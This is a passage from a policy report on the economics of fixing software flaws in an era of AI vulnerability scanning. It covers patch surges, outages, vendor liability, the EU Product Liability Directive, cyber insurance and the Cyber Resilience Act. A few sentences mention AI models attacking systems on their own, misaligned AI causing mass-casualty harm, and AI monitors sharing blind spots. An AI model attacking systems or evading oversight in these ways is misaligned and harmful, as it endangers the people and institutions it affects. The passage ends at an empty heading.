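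The number of flaws that attackers exploit has grown more slowly than the number published, though estimates differ. Cisco's research unit, Talos, found that published flaws rose by 105% over a year while additions to the KEV catalogue rose by 37%. VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit a steady share of published flaws, about 1.4%, which would mean that exploited flaws have roughly doubled too. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's threat researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025.

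By any of these counts, an operator that could tell which flaws mattered would need to fix only a small fraction of them quickly. This helps against criminals, who need only a few reliable ways in. The fraction may be larger against an AI that can write many attacks at once with little effort, since it is small partly because human attackers have limited effort to spare.

Faster patching by vendors can also make operators who are slow to install the patches less safe, because attackers can learn from a patch what was wrong with the old version. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare the old and patched versions and build an attack from the difference, which could be easier than discovering a new flaw.

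Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, sees signs that the surge in AI-prompted patches has peaked, according to a report in The Register cited by Hendrix and Faler. Talos also expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. If they are right, much of the cost is a one-time clean-up, and underinvestment will matter less afterwards. Overall counts of published flaws did not yet show a slowdown in mid-November. Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 in the first eight months of the year, and a rival count had reached 97,664 by mid-November. The difference implies about 16,000 a month since the end of August, compared with 10,740 in August. But a ten-week average could hide a peak in October, and Linux may be ahead of other software.

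The other cost that commentators have attached to the flood is the run of outages between 12 and 17 November. Senator Mark Warner blamed organisations that were rushing to patch, but the reported causes give this explanation little support. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, went through nine incidents and found only one with explicit reporting that it involved patching a vulnerability:

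| Organisation | Reported trigger |
|---|---|
| National Security Agency | A patch for flaws in PHP, a programming language |
| Federal Aviation Administration | Possibly a new router at a site in Arkansas |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in its own hardware systems |
| Workday, a payroll software company | Backup systems that wrote to live databases |
| Apple | An internal update |

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that a failure during a server upgrade played a part at Microsoft. Hochstein could find no clear cause at the other three organisations.

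Bank executives and the NSA have told Congress that the outages are related to fixing vulnerabilities, and they may know things that companies have not published. An "internal update" could also include a security fix. But in *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026), Mark Giles, research director at the company behind the outage tracker Downdetector, said the timing looked like "a bit of a coincidence". Downdetector's figures show outages becoming less common since about 2022, though they don't identify causes. One confirmed case shows that the danger is real, but not that hurried patching has become a major source of outages.

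### Whether fear will pay for the rest

Bank of America's response is the clearest sign that large firms will now pay to fix security flaws. *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the contractors joined 3,000 existing technical staff. The chief executive, Brian Moynihan, brought in outside help because he worried that the bank could not fix everything quickly enough, according to the Chinese report *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工* (CBINEWS, 2026).

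Moynihan put the cost at more than $200 million, but that includes work on money-laundering controls after heavy fines, and he did not say how much was spent on software. Government also played a part in the decision. Quartz (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with bank chiefs, including Moynihan, about the risks from Mythos. A bank that fears its regulators as well as hackers has more reason to spend on security than most companies do.

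Fear can still raise security spending a lot without any change in the law. In the Gordon–Loeb example, a firm that came to expect an attack would raise its spending from nothing to $400,000, though $900,000 would be best for society. Mythos seems to have alarmed some large firms in the same way. But fear changes only a firm's estimate of the danger, not the share of the harm it bears (*s*).

The benefit spreads further when the firm repairs components that others also use than when it repairs its own programs. Nothing published about Bank of America's contractors shows how much of their work went into shared components.

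The alarm over Mythos may also fade. Giles describes a cycle he has seen in banking over three or four years. A company launches something new and spends less on keeping its systems reliable, failures increase, customers complain, and the company invests again. His example concerns outages, but companies could easily fall into the same pattern with security, where success means that nothing visible happens. Moynihan expects the repair costs to decline and says the bank will not need the contractors in the long run. That plan is sensible if old code contains a limited stock of flaws that the bank is working through. But if each new generation of AI finds flaws the last one missed, the bank will have to keep paying after the alarm has passed.

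## Liability and insurance: who pays when insecure software causes harm

Liability law can change *s*, the share of the harm that falls on the payer, whereas fear of attack does not. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a financial reason to prevent it. Operators have sometimes had to pay, as Equifax did after its 2017 breach, but software vendors seldom have.

### Why vendors have seldom paid

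Suppose an attacker uses a flaw in a hospital's records system to shut the system down for a week. The hospital loses $3 million to cancelled appointments and overtime, and wants the vendor to pay.

The software licence is usually the first obstacle to recovering losses from a vendor, because licences commonly provide the product "as is" and limit damages to roughly what the customer paid. Dempsey (2025) reports in *The MAGA Case for Software Liability* that the US government's 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy criticised vendors for using their market position to impose such terms.

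The hospital could try suing in tort, the branch of law that covers harm outside a contract. But in the United States and many other countries, the economic loss rule generally prevents people from recovering in tort if they have lost only money, with no injury or damage to property. The rule exists partly because one accident can cost thousands of people a little money each, and partly because businesses can divide such losses between themselves by contract. The software vendor, however, disclaimed responsibility in its contract. A driver who paid more for fuel after the Colonial Pipeline attack had lost only money and had no contract with any of the software vendors involved.

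If a cyberattack forces a hospital to postpone an operation and the patient's condition worsens, the injury is physical, so the economic loss rule does not apply. But the patient still has to prove that a flaw in the vendor's software caused the injury. The attacker may have used a stolen password instead of the flaw, the hospital may have ignored a patch for months, and the patient might have got worse anyway. The vendor and the hospital hold most of the evidence.

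### When skipping a scan becomes negligent

Under a negligence rule, a vendor pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for harm its defective product causes, however careful it was. A safe harbour protects a company from some or all liability if it follows specified practices.

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while nobody was aboard. The American judge Learned Hand reasoned that a precaution is owed when

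*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *L* is the size of the loss, and *P* is the probability of a loss that the precaution would prevent. This is the comparison between *c* and *H* from the underinvestment argument. A company that meets Hand's standard therefore does the work that is worth doing for society, provided the court counts everyone's losses.

A hypothetical vendor sells hospital software. A successful attack would do $20 million of harm, nearly all of it to hospitals and patients. The software contains 20 serious flaws that cost $5,000 each to fix. AI reduces the cost of finding them from $600,000 for an expert review to $10,000 for a scan.

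| | Before AI | Cheap scanning | Cheap scanning, more attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of finding and fixing the 20 flaws (*B*) | $700,000 | $110,000 | $110,000 |
| Chance of an attack that this would prevent (*P*) | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Expected harm prevented (*P* × *L*) | $400,000 | $400,000 | $2 million |
| Negligent to skip the work? | No | Yes | Yes |

AI changes both sides of the comparison. In the last column, even the old $600,000 review would be worth buying, because attackers also have the new tools.

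The formula does not require perfect software. Suppose the scan also finds 180 minor flaws that together add half a percentage point to the chance of an attack. Fixing them all would cost $900,000 and prevent only $100,000 of expected harm, so a vendor could knowingly ship them without being negligent. This standard is more lenient than a duty to fix every known flaw, so it reduces the "tax on looking" that Sistany warns about. A vendor also gains little from avoiding a cheap scan if a court can hold it responsible for what the scan would have found.

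One of Hand's own rulings suggests that a court could treat a missing scan as negligence. In a 1932 case, tugboats had lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings that a cheap radio would have picked up. Few tugs carried radios, but Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Dempsey proposes a similar test for software, based on whether the developer could have avoided the flaw by using a reasonably available technique that eliminates that whole class of flaw. He notes that juries already consider whether better alternatives were available when they judge other products.

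AI scanning fits this test less well than the techniques Dempsey has in mind, such as programming languages that prevent memory errors. A scan finds individual flaws, and a different model might find different ones. The court would have to decide which model a careful vendor would have used, how much computing it should have paid for, and whether it should have scanned again when a better model came out. Skipping scans altogether will probably become hard for a vendor of important software to defend, but a vendor that ran a mediocre scan will have a better argument.

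Even a clear finding of negligence may not change what the vendor does. If the economic loss rule lets victims recover only $5 million of the $20 million, the vendor's expected liability in the middle column is $100,000, which is less than the $110,000 the work would cost.

### What Europe's new law covers

The European Union is about to make software vendors strictly liable for some kinds of harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), number 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 law that left unclear whether software was a product. The new law treats software as a product whether it runs on a customer's machine, inside a device or in the cloud. It applies to products marketed after 8 December 2026, corrected from 9 December in the original text, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

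Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a security vulnerability can make it defective. Vendors remain responsible for as long as they can supply updates. The directive does not require them to issue security updates, but they can be liable for harm that results when they don't. Vendors cannot exclude this liability through licence terms, and national law cannot cap it. They still owe the full amount if a hacker exploits the flaw.

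Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the vendor to hand over relevant evidence, which could include the results of its security scans, and must presume the product defective if the vendor refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. If a case is too technically complex for the claimant to prove a defect or causal link, the claimant may only need to show that it is likely. The vendor may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

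A vendor can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. The vendor's own knowledge is irrelevant, so failing to scan does not help its case. As publicly available AI scanners improve, this defence should become harder to use. Reed Smith reports that Finland does not allow it at all.

The main weakness of the directive is the range of harm it covers. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses:

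| Result of an attack | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A medical device fails and injures a patient | Yes, including for medically recognised psychological harm |
| A faulty heating controller damages someone's home | Yes |
| An attacker destroys someone's family photographs | Yes, if this causes a material loss, such as the cost of recovering them |
| An attacker destroys a hospital's records | No, because the hospital used the data professionally |
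| An attacker leaks patients' records | No, though data-protection law may provide compensation |
| A factory stops work and loses sales | No |

Much of the damage from the largest attacks falls in the last row. NotPetya cost Maersk and Merck enormous sums, but neither could have claimed them under this directive. The same is true of losses from the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion (Martin, 2026, *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*). Businesses can still agree between themselves who bears such losses, and the seller often has the stronger bargaining position. JPMorgan, for example, leaves its clients to bear losses caused by its AI agent (ActuIA, 2026, *Agents IA*).

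So the directive should raise *s* substantially for makers of devices that can injure people, such as insulin pumps and cars. It will raise *s* much less for makers of office software through which an attacker enters a company's network. It also leaves out most of the software that organisations already run, because the 1985 rules still apply to products marketed before the change, and an ordinary update does not make an old product new.

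EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many were late. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve that had drafts and seven that had taken early steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since finished too. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the German parliament passed the law on 8 October, but that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December. In general, a directive does not let one private party sue another until a country has adopted it, so victims in slower countries may have to wait for the new rights.

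### The American proposal and its fate

The 2023 US strategy called for shifting liability to companies that "fail to take reasonable precautions to secure their software". This negligence standard was milder than Europe's strict liability, and the strategy paired it with a safe harbour for vendors that developed and maintained their products securely. Congress did not pass the legislation that both required. Martin reports that the proposals stalled for years over how to define the standard of care, and that the Trump administration has since withdrawn several secure-software rules for federal suppliers.

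In *Design questions in the software liability debate*, Messieh (2024) describes software liability as a range of possible legal structures and says people have argued over their design for decades. A vague duty of "reasonable" care leaves vendors unsure what they must do, while a precise safe harbour can quickly go out of date. If a safe harbour written in 2023 required training for programmers and manual code review, a vendor could follow it, never run an AI scan, and owe nothing for the flaws a scan would have found. The European directive avoids this problem by giving vendors no general protection for following the rules.

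In February 2025, Dempsey argued that software liability would serve the new administration's own goals. He pointed out that the US government was on course to spend $5 billion replacing Chinese-made telephone equipment, yet the Chinese state-backed hackers known as Salt Typhoon had apparently entered American networks through weaknesses in Western products and practices. He also argued that the government wastes money when it buys flawed software and then pays for the consequences. He suggested starting with regulated infrastructure and the government's own purchases, which would not require a general liability law.

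He is persuasive about the harm, but less so about liability as the remedy. Several of his proposals would ban the purchase of products with well-known weaknesses, and a ban works without lawsuits. The administration's later rollback also suggests that the argument did not persuade it.

American interest in liability has partly shifted to the companies that make AI. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models that others misuse or that attack systems on their own. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for AI liability rules in Europe after the EU withdrew an earlier proposal. Such laws could encourage AI companies to prevent attacks like the one on Hugging Face, but would give the vendor of an old hospital system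 no reason to repair it.

Britain is considering vendor liability too. In its October 2026 budget, the government promised a consultation in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. Separately, the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, has proposed adding software to the legal definition of a product.

### Objections to making vendors pay

The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, has argued that liability would stifle innovation. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) offers some theoretical support. It analyzes a company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms. Like the maker of a shared software component, the supplier may invest too little in safety because it does not receive the full benefit. A minimum standard raises safety, but a strict one cuts profits and may slow adoption or drive the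 supplier out of the market. The analysis covers everyday failures, such as bad advice from a chatbot, and explicitly excludes catastrophes, where preventing harm might be worth losing some innovation.

Dempsey replies that many vendors are not innovating in security. Of the 25 entries on a widely used 2024 list of the most dangerous types of software weakness, 21 were also on the 2023 list. Better methods exist. Google wrote 1.5 million lines of Android 13 in Rust, a newer language, and found no memory-safety flaws in them. A vendor that must pay for old mistakes has more reason to adopt such methods. But rewriting everything is impractical even for Google, which has hundreds of millions of lines of older code.

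Another objection is that liability is unnecessary because customers already protect themselves. *The Law and Economics of Software Security*, written by Hahn and Layne-Farrar in about 2006 and partly funded by Microsoft, argued that businesses have fairly strong incentives to take precautions and that broad intervention was hard to justify. But customers cannot remove a flaw from a closed product that only the vendor can change, and the argument barely applies to patients and other bystanders.

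Small firms could suffer most, since a single lawsuit could ruin them. Januschewsky, who is about to release a first app, expects the directive to matter more to small software makers than the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament and Council made one concession to small firms, which lets a small software company and a larger manufacturer that uses its component agree that the manufacturer will not try to recover compensation from the small company. The injured person can still sue either company. This helps small component suppliers but not small companies that sell directly to the public.

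The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer maintainer is not liable under it. A manufacturer that builds the volunteer's code into a commercial product is liable for defects in that code. This puts the cost on a company that earns money from the code and gives it a reason to help maintain it. But it does not end free riding. Even if liability raised the value of the $200,000 audit in the earlier example from $100 to $1,000 for each of the 10,000 companies, no company would pay for it alone.

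The hardest objection to settle is that operators often share the blame. If a vendor releases a patch and a hospital ignores it for a year, making the vendor pay for all the harm would weaken the hospital's reason to install patches. Hahn and Layne-Farrar describe two scholars' proposals for dividing responsibility. Douglas Barnes would make both developers and users partly liable, while Kevin Pinkney would reduce a developer's liability if it corrects the flaw afterwards.

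The directive lets a court reduce the compensation of a person who carelessly failed to install an update. Its preamble adds that vendors should not be liable for a missing update that the owner simply did not install. The outcome is less clear when a hospital ignored the patch, a patient was hurt, and the flaw had been in the product from the start. The patient did nothing wrong, and another party's failure does not normally reduce what the vendor owes. Courts will probably have to settle this, and until they do, vendors have good reason to make their patches install automatically.

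### A firm can lose only what it owns

Even a perfect liability law cannot make a defendant pay more than it has, which is why the water utility was judgment-proof. The gap between the damage and what the defendant is able to pay can be much wider for a small vendor whose product many operators use.

Suppose a vendor worth $50 million makes control software for power stations. There is a 1% chance that an attack through its product will do $10 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $100 million. The vendor could remove the risk for $1 million. But it can lose at most $50 million, so its expected loss is only $500,000. It saves money by leaving the flaw in place, even though the repair would prevent expected harm of a hundred times its cost.

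Full legal liability has therefore raised *s* only to 0.5%, the ratio of the vendor's assets to the harm. In the Gordon–Loeb example, a firm with a share this small would accept about 14 times the right level of risk. The problem is smaller for Microsoft or Oracle, which could pay for a disaster on the scale of NotPetya. It is worst for small suppliers of specialised equipment, whose products may be just as important to a power station.

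Under the directive, governments may set up schemes to compensate victims when the liable company is insolvent, preferably without using public money. Such a scheme helps victims but gives companies no additional reason to prevent harm, because a bankrupt company loses no more than it would without the scheme. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) proposes liability rules that make companies bear the cost of rare disasters, together with firms that specialise in guaranteeing what AI systems do. Those guarantors would also need enough money to pay claims.

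Liability deters companies from causing harm because they may have to pay for it afterward. This doesn't work for the attacks that most concern people worried about misaligned AI, which could kill a large part of the population or destroy the institutions that enforce judgments. No company is large enough to pay for that harm, and nobody could collect the compensation. Reducing that risk depends on rules or spending that take effect before an attack.

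### What insurers require and what they leave out

Insurance could ease the problem of limited assets. A vendor worth $50 million might buy $500 million of liability cover, and its insurer would have a reason to inspect the software and charge less if it was secure. But a company that can lose only $50 million has little reason to pay for protection against larger claims. Many countries address the same problem among drivers by requiring liability insurance. The new directive does not require vendors to have any. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their existing policies cover the new claims.

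Most cyber insurance covers operators for costs such as investigating a breach, restoring systems and lost income. Insurers usually ask applicants to complete a questionnaire about their security. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many began to insist on two-factor authentication, reliable backups and software that detects intruders, but they often rely on the applicant's word that these are in place. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel an electronics company's policy, alleging that the company had wrongly claimed to use two-factor authentication throughout its systems. Insurers rarely examine a client's source code or require it to fix every known flaw.

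These conditions may have made some operators safer, but the effect is hard to measure. Careful companies may be more likely to qualify for insurance, so a lower breach rate among insured companies would not show that insurance caused it. Being insured can also make a company less careful, because the insurer will pay part of the loss. In 2021 researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, concluded that cyber insurance had not yet lived up to hopes that it would improve security. Many insurers have tightened their conditions since then, so that conclusion may now be too pessimistic.

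An insurer also has reason to demand only precautions that reduce its own payments. If a policy covers a hospital's lost income but not harm to patients, the insurer will care much more about backups that get the hospital running again than about preventing data leaks that mainly hurt patients. Insurance passes on whatever liability the law already imposes, so it does not make anyone account for losses that the law lets them ignore.

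Shared software also makes losses harder to insure, because one attack can hit many clients at once. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in any year, and collects $120 million a year in premiums. If the attacks are independent, it can expect about 100 claims a year, costing $100 million, and will rarely see more than 130. Now suppose instead that all the clients run the same component, and each year there is a 1% chance that an attack through it hits them all. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but in a year when that attack happens the insurer owes $10 billion, more than 80 years of premiums.

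Insurers protect themselves against such losses by capping what each policy pays, passing some of the risk to other insurers, and refusing to cover certain events. After the NotPetya attack, Merck's property insurers refused to pay about $1.4 billion, arguing that it was an act of war because Russia was behind it. New Jersey courts sided with Merck, and the remaining insurers settled in 2024. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, has required its cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. Many policies also exclude failures of the power grid or the internet.

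An attack by a misaligned AI with no government behind it might not count as war, so some policies could cover it for as long as the insurers had money to pay. But an AI that exploited the same flaw everywhere at once would cause the kind of correlated loss that insurers try to avoid. Widespread AI scanning could make losses more correlated. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI systems checking other AI systems can share blind spots. If insurers all required the same scanner, their clients would be left with the same undiscovered flaws.

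## Secure-by-design mandates and the EU Cyber Resilience Act

Liability makes a vendor pay only after the damage is done, and only up to what the vendor owns. A government can instead require vendors to make products secure before selling them, a principle known as secure by design. Such a rule can constrain even a small maker of power-station software that could never pay for the harm its product might cause. The rule's effect depends mostly on which products it covers and whether anyone checks them.

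### A pledge, a narrow law and a broad one

The mildest secure-by-design policy is a voluntary pledge. CISA launched its Secure by Design pledge in May 2024 with 68 software vendors, and more than 200 had signed within a year. Signers promised a good-faith effort, in the year after signing, towards seven goals, including wider use of two-factor authentication, fewer default passwords and more customers installing patches. They chose how to measure their own progress, and CISA could not penalise them for failing.

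Some signers reported real changes. AWS said that customers turned on two-factor authentication for more than 750,000 of the "root" accounts that control their systems between April and October 2024. But AWS had announced in October 2023, seven months before the pledge, that it would start requiring this, so the pledge explains little of the increase. Ivanti, another early signer, disclosed in January 2025 that attackers were using a previously unknown flaw in its remote-access software. The flaw was a memory error, a type that the pledge encouraged companies to reduce. Customers evidently could not infer much about a product's security from its maker's signature, though one incident does not show that the pledge failed, because old code takes years to replace.

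Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, in force since April 2024, is a narrow law that covers connected consumer products such as cameras and televisions. It bans default passwords that every unit shares, and it requires vendors to publish a contact for reporting flaws and say how long they will supply security updates. The password ban would have directly hindered Mirai, which got into devices by trying about 60 common default logins. The ban is also easy to enforce, since an inspector can buy a camera and try the password. But the law sets no minimum length of support, so a vendor can comply by announcing a very short one, and it does not cover equipment made for factories and utilities.

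The European Union's law is much broader:

| | CISA's pledge | British device law | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legally binding | No | Yes | Yes |
| Products | Signers' business software | Connected consumer products | Nearly all connected hardware and software |
| Main demand | Progress towards seven goals | Three specific rules | Secure design, then repairs for a set period |
| Maximum fine | None | £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue |

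In both laws, the higher of the two amounts is the maximum.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect directly or indirectly to a device or network, wherever the seller is based. It excludes medical devices, cars and certified aviation equipment, which have their own safety laws, and products made exclusively for defence. It covers a cloud service only if a product needs the service to work and that product's vendor built it. The Act therefore doesn't cover a hospital's insulin pumps or, in general, a records system that the hospital uses purely as a cloud service.

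Vendors of covered products must assess the security risks and design the product to suit them. Among other things, they must:

- ship the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings;
- control access, protect data and limit the openings available to an attacker;
- keep a software bill of materials (SBOM) that lists at least the product's top-level components;
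- test security regularly and fix vulnerabilities "without delay", in relation to the risk they pose;
- supply security updates free of charge, separately from new features where this is technically feasible.

The SBOM rule has two weaknesses. A list of top-level components might include a component but miss the copy of Java inside it, and vendors do not have to publish the list. A hospital that needs to find every copy of Java could still have to wait for its vendors to search.

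Vendors must continue repairs for a support period that reflects how long people can expect to use the product. The minimum is five years, unless the expected use is shorter. According to the Act's preamble, industrial control systems often stay in use much longer than five years, so their makers should offer longer support. Vendors must state the end date when they sell the product. Buyers can use this date to compare products, although they cannot judge from it how good the repairs will be.

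The preamble suggests, but does not require, that vendors consider handing the source code to another company or publishing it when support ends, so that others can make repairs. During the support period, a vendor can stop patching an older version of its software if customers can move to the latest one for free and without paying to change their equipment.

The Act puts duties on vendors, but operators still have to install the patches. Consumer products should generally install updates automatically unless the owner switches this off. The preamble exempts products for professional networks, especially in industrial settings where an unexpected update could interrupt operations. The exemption is reasonable, but it leaves water utilities and power companies with the cost of testing and installation.

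### Duties for open-source code

A volunteer who gives code away and makes no money from it has no obligations under the Act. A company that builds the code into a product it sells must choose the component with reasonable care and deal with any vulnerability it finds there. It must also report the vulnerability to the maintainer and share any patch it writes.

The duty to share weakens free riding on repairs. Suppose 10,000 companies use a library and one of them fixes a flaw in it. Previously, that company might have kept the patch in its private copy, but now it has to offer the patch to the maintainer, who can pass it on to the other 9,999. Each company can still wait for another to fix a flaw first, though it has less time to wait if it knows its own product is vulnerable. The maintainer still has to review the patch, and the Act provides no money for that.

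The Act creates a category between volunteers and vendors, called open-source software stewards. These are organisations, such as some foundations, that give lasting support to open-source projects meant for commercial use. They must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report exploited flaws in software they help develop. Authorities cannot fine them for any breach of the Act.

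The European Union also gave the European Commission, its executive body, the power to set up voluntary security checks for open-source software. Users and manufacturers, as well as developers, could pay for a check. That would give companies a shared way to examine a component they all depend on, but because the scheme is voluntary, each could still wait for another to pay first.

### Who checks the products

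Most vendors assess their own products. They write up the evidence, declare that the product meets the requirements and attach the CE mark, the sign of conformity already found on toys and electrical goods in Europe. Stricter procedures apply to particular kinds of product:

| Category | Examples | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Most software and devices | By the vendor |
| Important, class I | Browsers, operating systems, routers, baby monitors | By the vendor if it fully applies an approved standard or qualifying certification scheme, otherwise by an outside body |
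| Important, class II | Firewalls, software that runs virtual machines | By an outside body or through a qualifying certification scheme |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart-meter gateways | As for class II, unless the Commission requires an EU certificate |

Class I also includes some internet-connected toys, but neither class lists industrial control systems, which the Commission's 2022 proposal had included. Under the final law, a manufacturer can generally assess its own pump controller, even if the controller contains a security chip that would need stricter assessment if sold separately.

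Outside assessment would not guarantee better results. Vendors choose their own assessors, which gives assessors an incentive to be lenient to win business, a problem Anderson criticised in the Common Criteria. The Act's requirement that assessors be independent and competent should help, but it does not remove that incentive.

National authorities can demand the vendor's documents and have products withdrawn from sale. They must carry out joint inspections across several countries, and may buy products under a false identity for these inspections. How often authorities make these checks will matter a great deal, because a vendor's self-assessment is close to a pledge if nobody reads it.

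### A pump controller sold in 2024

The Act takes effect in stages. Since 11 September 2026 vendors have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the deadlines:

1. Within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, the vendor sends an early warning.
2. Within 72 hours of learning about it, the vendor sends general information and an initial assessment.
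3. No later than 14 days after a patch or other remedy is available, the vendor sends a final report.

Vendors must also report severe security incidents, for example when an attacker slips malicious code into their update channel. The first two deadlines are the same, and the final report is due a month after the second. Each report goes to a national response team and normally to ENISA.

None of these deadlines requires a vendor to release a patch. The third deadline, of 14 days, starts only when a remedy exists, so a vendor that never produces one never has to meet it, although the national team can ask for progress reports. The duty to fix vulnerabilities is in the rest of the Act, nearly all of which applies to vendors from 11 December 2027. Even then, that duty generally does not cover products already on the market.

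Suppose a company sells a connected pump controller to a water utility in June 2024. The table shows what the Act would require of the company in a series of events.

| Event | The maker's duty |
|---|---|
| January 2027: the maker finds a serious flaw, with no sign of attacks | None |
| March 2028: the maker learns that attackers are exploiting it | Report it and inform affected users, but no duty to write a patch |
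| April 2028: the maker releases a patch anyway | Send the final report within 14 days |
| 2029: the utility replaces a broken circuit board with an identical spare | None for the spare |
| 2029: the utility buys a new controller of the same model | All the Act's duties for the new unit |
| 2030: the maker sells an update that adds risky remote-control features it had not planned for | All the Act's duties for the updated product |

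The last row describes a substantial modification, the only event that brings an old product fully under the Act. A modification is substantial if it affects the product's compliance with the security requirements or alters its intended purpose. An ordinary security patch does not count, so the maker can repair an old controller without taking on new obligations. But the maker has a reason to avoid adding features to old products, so the utility may have to buy a new controller to get new features.

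The rule in the fifth row may help owners of older units. The Act applies to each unit separately, so a company that still sells a 2020 design in 2028 must remove known exploitable flaws from the new units. If the hardware is the same, giving the patch to owners of older units should cost little. But the Act does not require the company to do this, and a company that has stopped selling the model has no new units to patch.

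The Irish National Cyber Security Centre's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that products put on the market before December 2027 are exempt from the design rules, but says the reporting duty applies to them if they are "currently available on the EU market". The Act's wording seems broader, since it applies the duty to every relevant product put on the market before that date, including models no longer on sale.

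Other EU laws leave much of the same gap. The new Product Liability Directive does not apply to a controller sold in 2024 either. A separate directive requires many infrastructure operators to manage their security risks, but an operator cannot rewrite the maker's code. It can disconnect the controller or, if it has the money, replace it.

### How a mandate raises money

Under a mandate, buyers pay for hardening through higher product prices. In the earlier example of hidden quality, buyers would not pay for security that cost the vendor $20 per copy and saved each buyer $60. If the law makes every competing vendor spend the $20, none can undercut the others by leaving the security out. In a competitive market, the price rises by about $20 and each buyer is about $40 better off.

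The same mechanism works when the harm falls on strangers, a problem that labels cannot fix. In the earlier webcam example, a mandate would remove the insecure $30 model from the shops and leave the secure one at $40. Each buyer would then pay an extra $10 towards protecting other people, and no parliament would have to vote for the money each year.

This also suggests why legislators were reluctant to include old products. The maker of the pump controller set its price in 2024 and cannot go back to its customers for more. A duty to repair every unit ever sold would have added costs without income to cover them, and a company with many old units and few new sales might have closed. The money to harden those units has to come from somewhere other than the sale price.

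Much of the cost of compliance is the same however many units a vendor sells. If testing, paperwork and five years of patches cost €500,000 for one product, a vendor has to add 50 cents to the price of each unit if it sells a million, but €100 if it sells 5,000. Large companies therefore gain an advantage, and some small ones may leave the European market. That might be an improvement when the vendor never repaired its products, but losing one of only two suppliers of a specialised controller would leave utilities with less choice and probably higher prices.

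Higher prices can also delay hardening, because a utility with little money may keep running its old, exempt controller for a few more years. Economists have described the same effect in pollution rules that apply only to new cars, which can encourage people to keep older, dirtier ones.

The price mechanism also relies on enforcement, because a vendor that ignores the law can undercut those that obey it. Suppose a company with €100 million in annual revenue could save €1 million by not complying. Its maximum fine is €15 million, because the law sets the limit at €15 million or 2.5% of annual revenue, whichever is higher. If the fine is the only consequence, ignoring the law pays whenever the chance of the maximum fine is below about 7%. The authorities can also stop the product's sale, which could cost the company far more than the fine. A mandate suits small vendors better than liability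 in one respect, because before any disaster happens, authorities can threaten a penalty the company can pay.

Customers outside Europe may benefit too, because a vendor that has fixed a flaw for European customers has little reason to maintain a vulnerable version for everyone else. They are less certain to benefit from services that cost money for each customer, such as long-term support, which a vendor could restrict to the EU.

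### What the Commission expected it to cost

When the Commission proposed the law in 2022, it estimated that compliance would cost vendors up to about €29 billion in total, or about 2% of the market's €1,485 billion in sales. It expected companies to save roughly €180–290 billion a year because of fewer or less damaging security incidents.

The cost figure combines the costs of meeting the new requirements, product assessment, documentation and reporting. The benefit figure is a projection of how much the law would reduce companies' losses from incidents. Nobody could measure this in advance, because no comparable law existed. In its case for the law, the Commission also cited an estimate that cybercrime cost the world €5.5 trillion in 2021. The projected saving is about 3–5% of that.

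Global estimates like these are shaky, and Romanosky's much lower figures for typical incidents suggest they may be too high. But even if vendors had to pay the full €29 billion every year, the lower estimate of the benefits would have to be more than six times too high before the law cost more than it saved. Because the benefit estimate measures savings to companies, it also leaves out much of the harm to patients and other bystanders, which is the strongest reason for a mandate.

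The estimates of costs and benefits both predate cheap AI searches for software flaws. Vendors now have more known flaws to fix, though each may take less work, and attackers have better tools. More frequent attacks would make prevention more valuable, so a new estimate might show higher benefits, but we can't work out how much higher from the old one.

### Early signs

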